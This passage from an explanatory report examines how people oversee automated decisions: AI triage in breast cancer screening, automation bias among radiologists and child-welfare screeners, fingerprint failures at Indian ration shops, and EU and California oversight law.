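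Overdiagnosis is also a concern, because much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2.

### New studies in Norway, France and England

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) discuss a Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues, who ran a commercial AI on 30,724 past examinations that used tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from several X-rays. Given a randomly chosen woman with cancer and a randomly chosen woman without it, the AI would score the woman with cancer higher 93% of the time. Giving the AI the women's earlier scans did not significantly improve this result.

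Moshina and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the AI read every scan first and radiologists read only the high-risk ones. Human readings would fall by about 70%, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers it had found at screening. This would go well beyond MASAI. Having one radiologist instead of two read every scan would cut readings by only 50%, so a 70% cut means that at least 40% of scans would have no human reader.

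Tourasse and colleagues studied AI in the French programme as an extra check on mammograms that human readers had already classified as normal or benign. If the AI misses a cancer, the woman is no worse off than she was after the human reading, but a false alarm means someone has to review the mammogram again.

England's EDITH trial should provide a direct comparison of two arrangements. It launched in November 2026 and plans to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three groups, with each clinic day assigned to one of them at random:

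| Group | First reading | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screening | Radiologist or other trained reader | A second person reads the scan |
| AI as second reader | One person | The AI looks for cancers that the person may have missed |
| AI as triage | AI, with its result shown to the readers | One person reads low-risk scans and two read high-risk scans |

In the final stage, people settle any disagreement about whether to recall a woman. Scans in the triage group with a very high score always go to this stage, so a single reader can't dismiss one. If the AI can't process a mammogram, for example because the woman has breast implants, two people read it as usual, but this covers only exceptions that the software recognises.

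The researchers want to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. They will also record interval cancers over three years and study readers' behaviour, including batch length and time on task. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

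### How sorting changes the reader's task

When an AI sorts scans by risk, it changes how often a reader should expect to find cancer in each group. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the AI puts 1,000 scans in a high-risk group that contains 52 of the cancers. About one in 19 scans in that group shows a cancer, compared with one in 1,125 in the rest.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested how readers respond to such a change, using 758 old Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists shared the readings and held the usual discussions, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with AI scores and marks. They did not know what share of the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compared their decisions with those of the radiologists who had originally screened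 the women, when cancer was rare:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The study radiologists found many more cancers than the original ones, but they would also have recalled a third of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became readier to report it. That fits the research on rare targets, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the figures imply that d′, the measure of how well readers distinguish women with cancer from healthy women, fell from about 2.4 to 1.3. One likely reason is that the original radiologists had information, such as the women's biopsy history, that the study radiologists lacked.

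When the radiologists then used AI, they recalled fewer women and missed more cancers, which brought their results closer to the AI's. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had previously missed. They also correctly cleared 71 more healthy women, and d′ rose to about 1.8. The AI's own figures imply a d′ of about 2.2, so the radiologists using AI still distinguished women with cancer from healthy women less well than the AI alone. Because everyone read without AI first, practice may also have affected the results.

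The 39 lost cancers illustrate a danger of sorting cases and then showing the reader another verdict. The AI's cutoff had been set for ordinary screening. At six cancers per 1,000 women, an AI with these figures would be wrong about roughly one in 500 of the scans it did not flag. In the study set, where half the women had cancer, it was wrong about nearly one in four. The reassuring verdict looked the same on the screen as it would in ordinary screening, but it deserved far less trust. A hospital that gives radiologists a high-risk group should tell them roughly how common cancer is in that group, and check that any advice on the screen takes this rate into account.

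### Why AI advice did not help on average

Even without such sorting, radiologists can find it hard to combine an AI's predictions with their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them.

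The average combined two opposite effects. The AI's predictions tended to help radiologists when the AI was confident and to harm their performance when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reasoner and found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two as independent, even though both came largely from the same image.

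An example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has a lesion. A shadow on the X-ray makes a lesion three times as likely as no lesion, so the odds become 3 to 1, a 75% probability. The AI's prediction, taken alone, would also justify odds of 3 to 1. If the prediction is based on something else in the image, the radiologist should multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, a 90% probability. If it is based on the same shadow, the odds should stay at 3 to 1. A radiologist who always multiplies will be too sure of a lesion whenever the AI's prediction is based on what the radiologist already saw. This is less of a problem with clinical history, because the AI wasn't given it.

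Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how best to divide the work if radiologists keep making these mistakes. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's advice. The AI would decide cases where its confidence is high, because a radiologist may override a correct answer. A radiologist would decide the uncertain cases without seeing the AI's prediction, which is likely to confuse more than it helps.

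Agarwal and colleagues' experiment tested one AI and one way of showing its predictions, and it did not put the division of cases into practice. PRAIM suggests that some forms of advice can work. Its safety net alerted radiologists only when the AI was confident and they had already reached a verdict, so it avoided showing the kind of uncertain predictions that did harm in the experiment. But Agarwal and colleagues' argument still applies to scans that the AI is confident are normal, where a human reading might add little.

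### Should anyone read the scans that the AI calls normal?

PRAIM provides the best argument for letting the AI clear such scans alone. In the group with AI, the software tagged 154,891 scans "normal", and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. At an average of 39 seconds per reading, having two radiologists read each of these scans would take about 3,400 hours of their time, or 170 hours per cancer found. The remaining scans would take less than two and a half hours per cancer.

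Reading the tagged scans also led to 1,905 recalls, so about 94 healthy women were called back for every cancer found. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read these scans, the estimated detection rate was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate was 15% lower. A programme short of radiologists could leave these scans unread and use the time to see women with suspicious scans sooner.

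Opponents can accept these figures and still object, because the higher detection rate comes mostly from the safety net, and a programme could keep that while still having people read the normal scans. The 204 cancers that the safety net helped to find therefore don't compensate for the 20 that would be missed. The time saved and the false alarms avoided have to justify missing those 20.

The loss might also be larger than 20. In the group without AI, radiologists did not see the software's tags and found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that it would have tagged "normal", nearly twice the rate in the AI group. Radiologists may have looked less carefully at scans tagged "normal", although they recalled slightly more of those women and the groups were not randomised. The difference is therefore only a reason to measure the loss without showing readers the tag.

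How much a programme loses also depends heavily on the AI and its cutoff. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran an open-source AI called Mirai on 114,229 past mammograms, of which 864 were from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. They simulated clearing scans at two different cutoffs:

| | Cautious cutoff | Higher cutoff |
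|---|---|---|
| Scans cleared | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers among the cleared scans | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had found | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers radiologists had missed in the other scans | 129 | 66 |
| Healthy women spared a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The third row is the fairest measure of the harm, since radiologists had missed the other cleared cancers anyway. With fewer scans to read, radiologists might make up for this harm by finding more cancers in the rest. With the cautious cutoff, they would have to find 30 of the 129 cancers they had previously missed, or 23%. Bernstein and colleagues use 30% as an illustration, but nobody knows what share radiologists would actually find. With the higher cutoff, even finding all 66 previously missed cancers would not make up for losing 141.

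Evidence from chest X-rays is more favourable but less reliable. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and concluded that AI is ready to sort normal from abnormal X-rays without a radiologist. Its combined sensitivity was 97.8%, and it cleared 42% of X-rays on average. But only two studies followed patients as they arrived, and five had a high risk of bias.

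The most impressive result, a sensitivity of 99.9%, came from a Russian study of 575,549 X-rays. The review's figures for it include no false alarms, which would mean that 45% of the people screened had an abnormal X-ray, while the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. If some of the flagged X-rays were really normal, the true sensitivity was lower.

In an Indian study in the same review, the AI missed a third of all the abnormal X-rays. It cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays, and only one in 1,000 of those it cleared was abnormal, almost the same rate as for the Russian system. Such a low rate can be misleadingly reassuring, so, as with the factory filters, a buyer should ask what share of the abnormal cases the system clears.

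Breast screening programmes currently have a good case for replacing the second reader on low-risk scans, because the MASAI randomised trial tested this. The evidence for removing the last reader comes mainly from recalculating old results. EDITH won't settle whether the last reader can be removed, because at least one person reads every image in all three of its groups.

A programme that removes the last reader will need another way to notice when the AI gets worse. Checking a random sample works poorly in breast screening. At PRAIM's rate, radiologists would find one cancer in about 7,700 cleared scans, so they would usually find none in a sample of 1,500. Testing the AI on a fixed set of mammograms with known cancers would reveal a change in the software much sooner, but not a problem with a new type of X-ray machine. The programme should therefore have people read every scan from a new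 machine until they have seen enough cancers to know that the AI still detects them.

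## Reviewing automated decisions about people

Mistakes in decisions about people often go undiscovered, unlike cancers that screening misses, which usually come to light eventually. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and an employer never sees the work of someone it didn't hire, so neither organisation's records show when the system wrongly rejected someone.

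People can also disagree about what the right answer was. No test can settle whether an office was right to investigate a family, the way an electrical test can settle whether a circuit board is defective. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes diagnosis, where somebody could in principle find out the truth, from predicting what people will do, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong. Nobody can expect reviewers to spot every prediction that will fail, but they have a better chance of spotting decisions based on wrong or missing facts.

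The person affected by an automated decision is often the best source of the facts needed to review it. For example, a benefits claimant may know at once that the office has confused them with someone of the same name.

### Fingerprints at the ration shop

India's Aadhaar system gives residents an identity number linked to their fingerprints, irises and photograph. Many ration shops, which supply subsidised grain to poor households, check a customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar before handing over the grain, to stop people from collecting other households' rations. But the check can fail if age or manual labour has worn down the customer's fingerprints, and it fails when the shop's device can't connect to the network. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists "Aadhaar Biometric Exclusion" among real-world failures, alongside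 the Boeing 737 MAX and the Equifax data breach.

The device is meant to detect impostors, so rejecting a genuine customer is a false alarm. A customer with no readable fingerprints is also an exception, but the device may respond to them as it would to an impostor.

Suppose 1,000 people try to collect food from a shop in a month, and ten of them are impostors. The device that checks their identity rejects all ten, but it also rejects 2% of the 990 genuine customers, or about 20 people. About two-thirds of the people it turns away are therefore entitled to the food. These figures are invented, but wherever failed readings are more common than fraud, most of the people rejected will be genuine customers.

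The 2% average also doesn't show whether the same people keep failing. If failures were random, almost nobody would fail three months in a row. But a labourer with worn fingertips may fail every month, and while trying again can help with a bad connection, it won't help them.

The shopkeeper may have known this customer for years and has the knowledge to correct the error, but may lack the power to do so if the device doesn't record a sale without a match. India's rules have provided for fallbacks, such as a code sent to the customer's phone or a written register of exceptions. But some customers have no phone, and some shopkeepers have never heard of the register or fear being accused of fraud for using it.

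A dishonest shopkeeper could invent exceptions and sell the grain, which is a reason to limit the shopkeeper's discretion. But an official can check for this afterwards by visiting a random sample of the households in the register. A later correction can't undo a month without food, so it makes sense to hand over the food first and then investigate.

For a remedy to work, therefore, someone must be able to release the food that day, and the customer needs a way to prove identity that doesn't depend on whatever has just failed. There must also be a lasting record, so that a customer whose fingerprints never work doesn't have to argue the case again every month. Somebody also has to count failures by customer as well as by shop, because the same 20 people may account for all the failures at a shop with a 98% success rate.

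### What appeals can and can't find

Most organisations rely on the affected person to start the review by appealing. Like the factory inspector's two-step task of locating a flaw and then rejecting the part, this works only as well as both steps together:

share of wrong refusals corrected = share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 people. If 20 of them appeal and reviewers correct 80% of those cases, 16 people get their money. Perfect reviewers would raise this only to 20. If a clearer letter persuaded 40 people to appeal, the same reviewers would correct 32 cases. An office may get few appeals because its system works well, or because claimants don't know that a machine was involved, can't tell what it got wrong or can't wait for an answer.

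Appeals are a valuable way to choose cases for review, because people who appeal often have information that the automated system lacked. A reviewer who only rereads the file misses that information and will tend to repeat the system's mistake. Reviewers should ask what is missing from the file and be able to act on the answer.

Appeals reveal only errors that hurt the claimant, since hardly anyone appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received. They also come disproportionately from people with the time and confidence to complain. An office that wants to know how often its system is wrong should contact a random sample of the people it refused and check a random sample of the claims it paid.

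### When a fault gave screeners the wrong score

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what experienced staff did when a system gave them wrong information about real families. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners answer calls to a child-welfare hotline and decide which ones the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to score each call from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that the county will later remove a child from the home and the chance of another call about the child. If the removal score is at least 18, the screen shows a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

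A fault sometimes caused the software to read a zero where the records contained something else. Most of the scores were still equal or close to the correct ones, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls where screeners had a choice and compared them with the scores screeners had seen.

| What the screen showed | Share of calls investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory", all calls | 66% |
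| "Mandatory", but only because of an error | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, other calls | About 30% |

Screeners did not follow the tool blindly, since they treated calls with the same displayed score differently. They did not ignore it either, because among calls whose correct score put them in the mandatory category, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards.

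The screeners had heard the call and could open the records, which still held the correct information. A screener who judged the family on that evidence would often have made the right decision without noticing the fault in the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, although screeners might also have trusted that display and stopped opening the records.

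Screeners were better at resisting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. More than half of the calls wrongly marked "mandatory" still led to an investigation, and at lower scores, screeners investigated calls whose scores were too high about as often as correctly scored ones. In the cockpit experiments, by contrast, an aid's failure to alert people could keep them from looking at all. Hotline screeners have to deal with every call, so a low score doesn't keep them from seeing the case. They may also have feared leaving a child in danger more than sending an unnecessary investigator.

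Later outcomes suggest that many of these decisions were sound. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. No such check exists for families that nobody investigated. The "correct" score is only what the tool would have shown without the fault, and it can also be wrong about a family.

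These conditions were favourable because the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and because the fault affected the tool's information but not theirs. An error in the county's records could have affected both the screeners and the tool. The study is therefore stronger evidence for giving reviewers their own source of evidence than for trusting reviewers in general.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If that is typical, an error that moves a family's score from 9 to 12 may do little harm, while one that pushes it to 20 is much more likely to affect the decision.

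### Reviewers with preferences of their own

When the right answer is open to dispute, discretion allows reviewers to act on prejudice as well as knowledge. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human review prevents discrimination.

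The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. In 2023, each of 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the same countries looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their choices had done. A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had one that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

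The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men and Germans.

This is a poor result for human review as a safeguard, but the professionals were not just obeying the AI. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Their own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. The AI's bias and the professionals' bias both influenced the result, without cancelling each other out.

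The experiment paid participants only a few euros and used made-up jobs and loans, so it is weak evidence of how much discrimination occurs in real hiring. The "fair" AI could also have picked up differences between groups through income, which it used. And the professionals had a reason to follow the discriminatory AI, because it was more accurate on the researchers' data (about 91% against 85%). In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to overrule AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, along with monitoring final decisions for bias and giving decision-makers data about their own decisions. Monitoring seems the most important, since a single decision rarely reveals bias.

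People can also be more willing to let a machine's error stand when it hurts someone. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers believed a colleague had given the mark, and others believed an AI had. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. In the harsh version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and in the lenient version only one was, making the fair mark 2. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

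| Average distance from the fair mark | "Colleague's" mark | "AI's" mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh version | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient version | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap in the harsh version by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. The difference in the lenient version could have been due to chance. Teachers who saw the AI as more capable tended to leave more of its harsh mark in place, although they were asked how capable they thought it was only after they had graded.

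The label mattered less than the size of the errors that remained under either label. The original mark was three points off, and the teachers' own marks were still off by about 1.5 points in the harsh version and more than 1.8 in the lenient one, even though the checklist made the correct mark clear. No teachers graded the exercise without first seeing a mark, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining error came from anchoring on the original mark of 5.

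Some of it may also reflect the teachers' ideas about grading. Several said they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account. A reviewer who knows that a student missed a month of lessons has information the machine lacks. But the same discretion lets a teacher favour a student they like, and no one can tell the two apart from the final mark alone. If teachers wrote a brief reason, at least for a sample of cases, someone else could check.

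### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

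An organisation might try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by hiring someone to approve whatever the machine decides. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. How people use a score therefore matters as well as who formally makes the decision, but the court set no threshold for how much reliance is too much.

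Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, called the deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives people affected by decisions made using many of these systems a right to an explanation of the AI's role.

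Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty falls on the provider, while the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. A provider can add an on-screen warning but doesn't control how many cases an overseer has to review. A breach would also be hard to prove, because showing that an overseer relied too much on the machine usually requires knowing what the right decision was.

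Awareness of automation bias does not reliably prevent it. Students in Skitka's study made fewer commission errors after learning about the bias but no fewer omission errors, and professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI even after a warning about it.

The rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is stricter. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement where it would be disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, who make up many of the likely users. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1%. But a false match is usually someone who looks like the suspect, so the same faces will tend to fool both people. With a correlation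 of 0.4 between their errors, both would confirm 4.6%. The second check is still worthwhile, but much less so if both people have only the same two photographs to compare.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The GDPR already applies.

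California has passed a narrower law that gives more detail on what the reviewer must do. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that also covered hiring and promotion, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements", HR Dive reported. Its successor requires human review and notices only for discipline and dismissal. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

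According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person can't corroborate the decision or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive a written notice that names someone to contact, and can ask for a description of the data the system used about them. In a dispute over a decision that involved such a system, the employer must show that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system.

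Requiring corroboration is better than only requiring a person to be involved, because a reviewer who finds no support for the machine's answer can't let it stand. But the law allows the reviewer to use the same data that produced the output. If a warehouse's scanner failed to record half of a worker's parcels, the records would seem to confirm that the worker was slow. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft went further and required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". Employers can still choose to do this by looking at the work itself or talking to witnesses, and the worker is an obvious person to ask.

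The penalty is $500 per violation, although courts can order other remedies. A proper investigation of a dismissal could easily cost more than $500 in staff time, so the penalty alone gives employers little reason to do one.

### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they assume people can oversee the algorithms, when most of the evidence suggests they can't. He also argued that by promising a safeguard that doesn't work, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the results.

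Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

The first part of the argument is too sweeping if it means that people never correct machines, since the Allegheny screeners did. But they succeeded because they had information from the call, the records and years of practice, and a rule that merely requires a human reviewer guarantees none of these. The second part is harder to test because nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected if they couldn't have promised a human check. It is still plausible, because such a promise is easy to make and an agency rarely has to show that the review works.

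Some defenders of oversight reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) links oversight to fairness in several ways, including by making particular people accountable for what the AI does. This is a benefit only if those people have real control. Otherwise the reviewer becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not prevent, which is part of Green's objection.

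Laux and Ruschemeier propose improving the rules by having the AI Act's technical standards refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, and by making both providers and deployers responsible for the result. A company could then no longer meet its duty just by adding a warning if research showed that such warnings don't work. In an earlier paper, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI* (2023), Laux argued that the rules should be designed for overseers who will make mistakes, and should include checks on them like those democracies place on officials. Neither proposal requires a deployer to prove that its own reviewers catch errors, so they would only partly close the gap that Green identified.

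The EDPS accepts much of Green's diagnosis. In its 2025 paper on oversight, it warns that adding a person doesn't by itself improve decisions and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability. It calls oversight "effective" only if it tangibly improves outcomes. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises organisations to presume that the system is making the decisions and build safeguards accordingly. Managers can use this presumption as a test. If they would be uncomfortable letting the system decide alone, they should ask what the current reviewers are adding.

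Green's approach and these replies can be combined. An agency could test its reviewers with seeded errors before a system goes live and publish the results, which would supply the evidence Green asks for and a standard regulators could enforce. They differ most over what should happen when reviewers fail the test. Under Green's proposal, an agency that can't show its oversight works shouldn't adopt the system. That may be right for a system that cuts off people's food. But the alternative is usually an official working alone, and the professionals who had no AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment discriminated too. The agency should compare the results of every available arrangement, including the one the system would replace.

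Reviewers who look at one case at a time will also miss some flaws. In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust grades according to each school's past results. The EDPS paper reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that disadvantaged students suffered most. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. A reviewer could have checked any one student's grade and found that the algorithm had followed its rules correctly, because the fault was in the rules themselves, which judged students by their schools' past results. The government dropped the algorithm's grades only after students protested.
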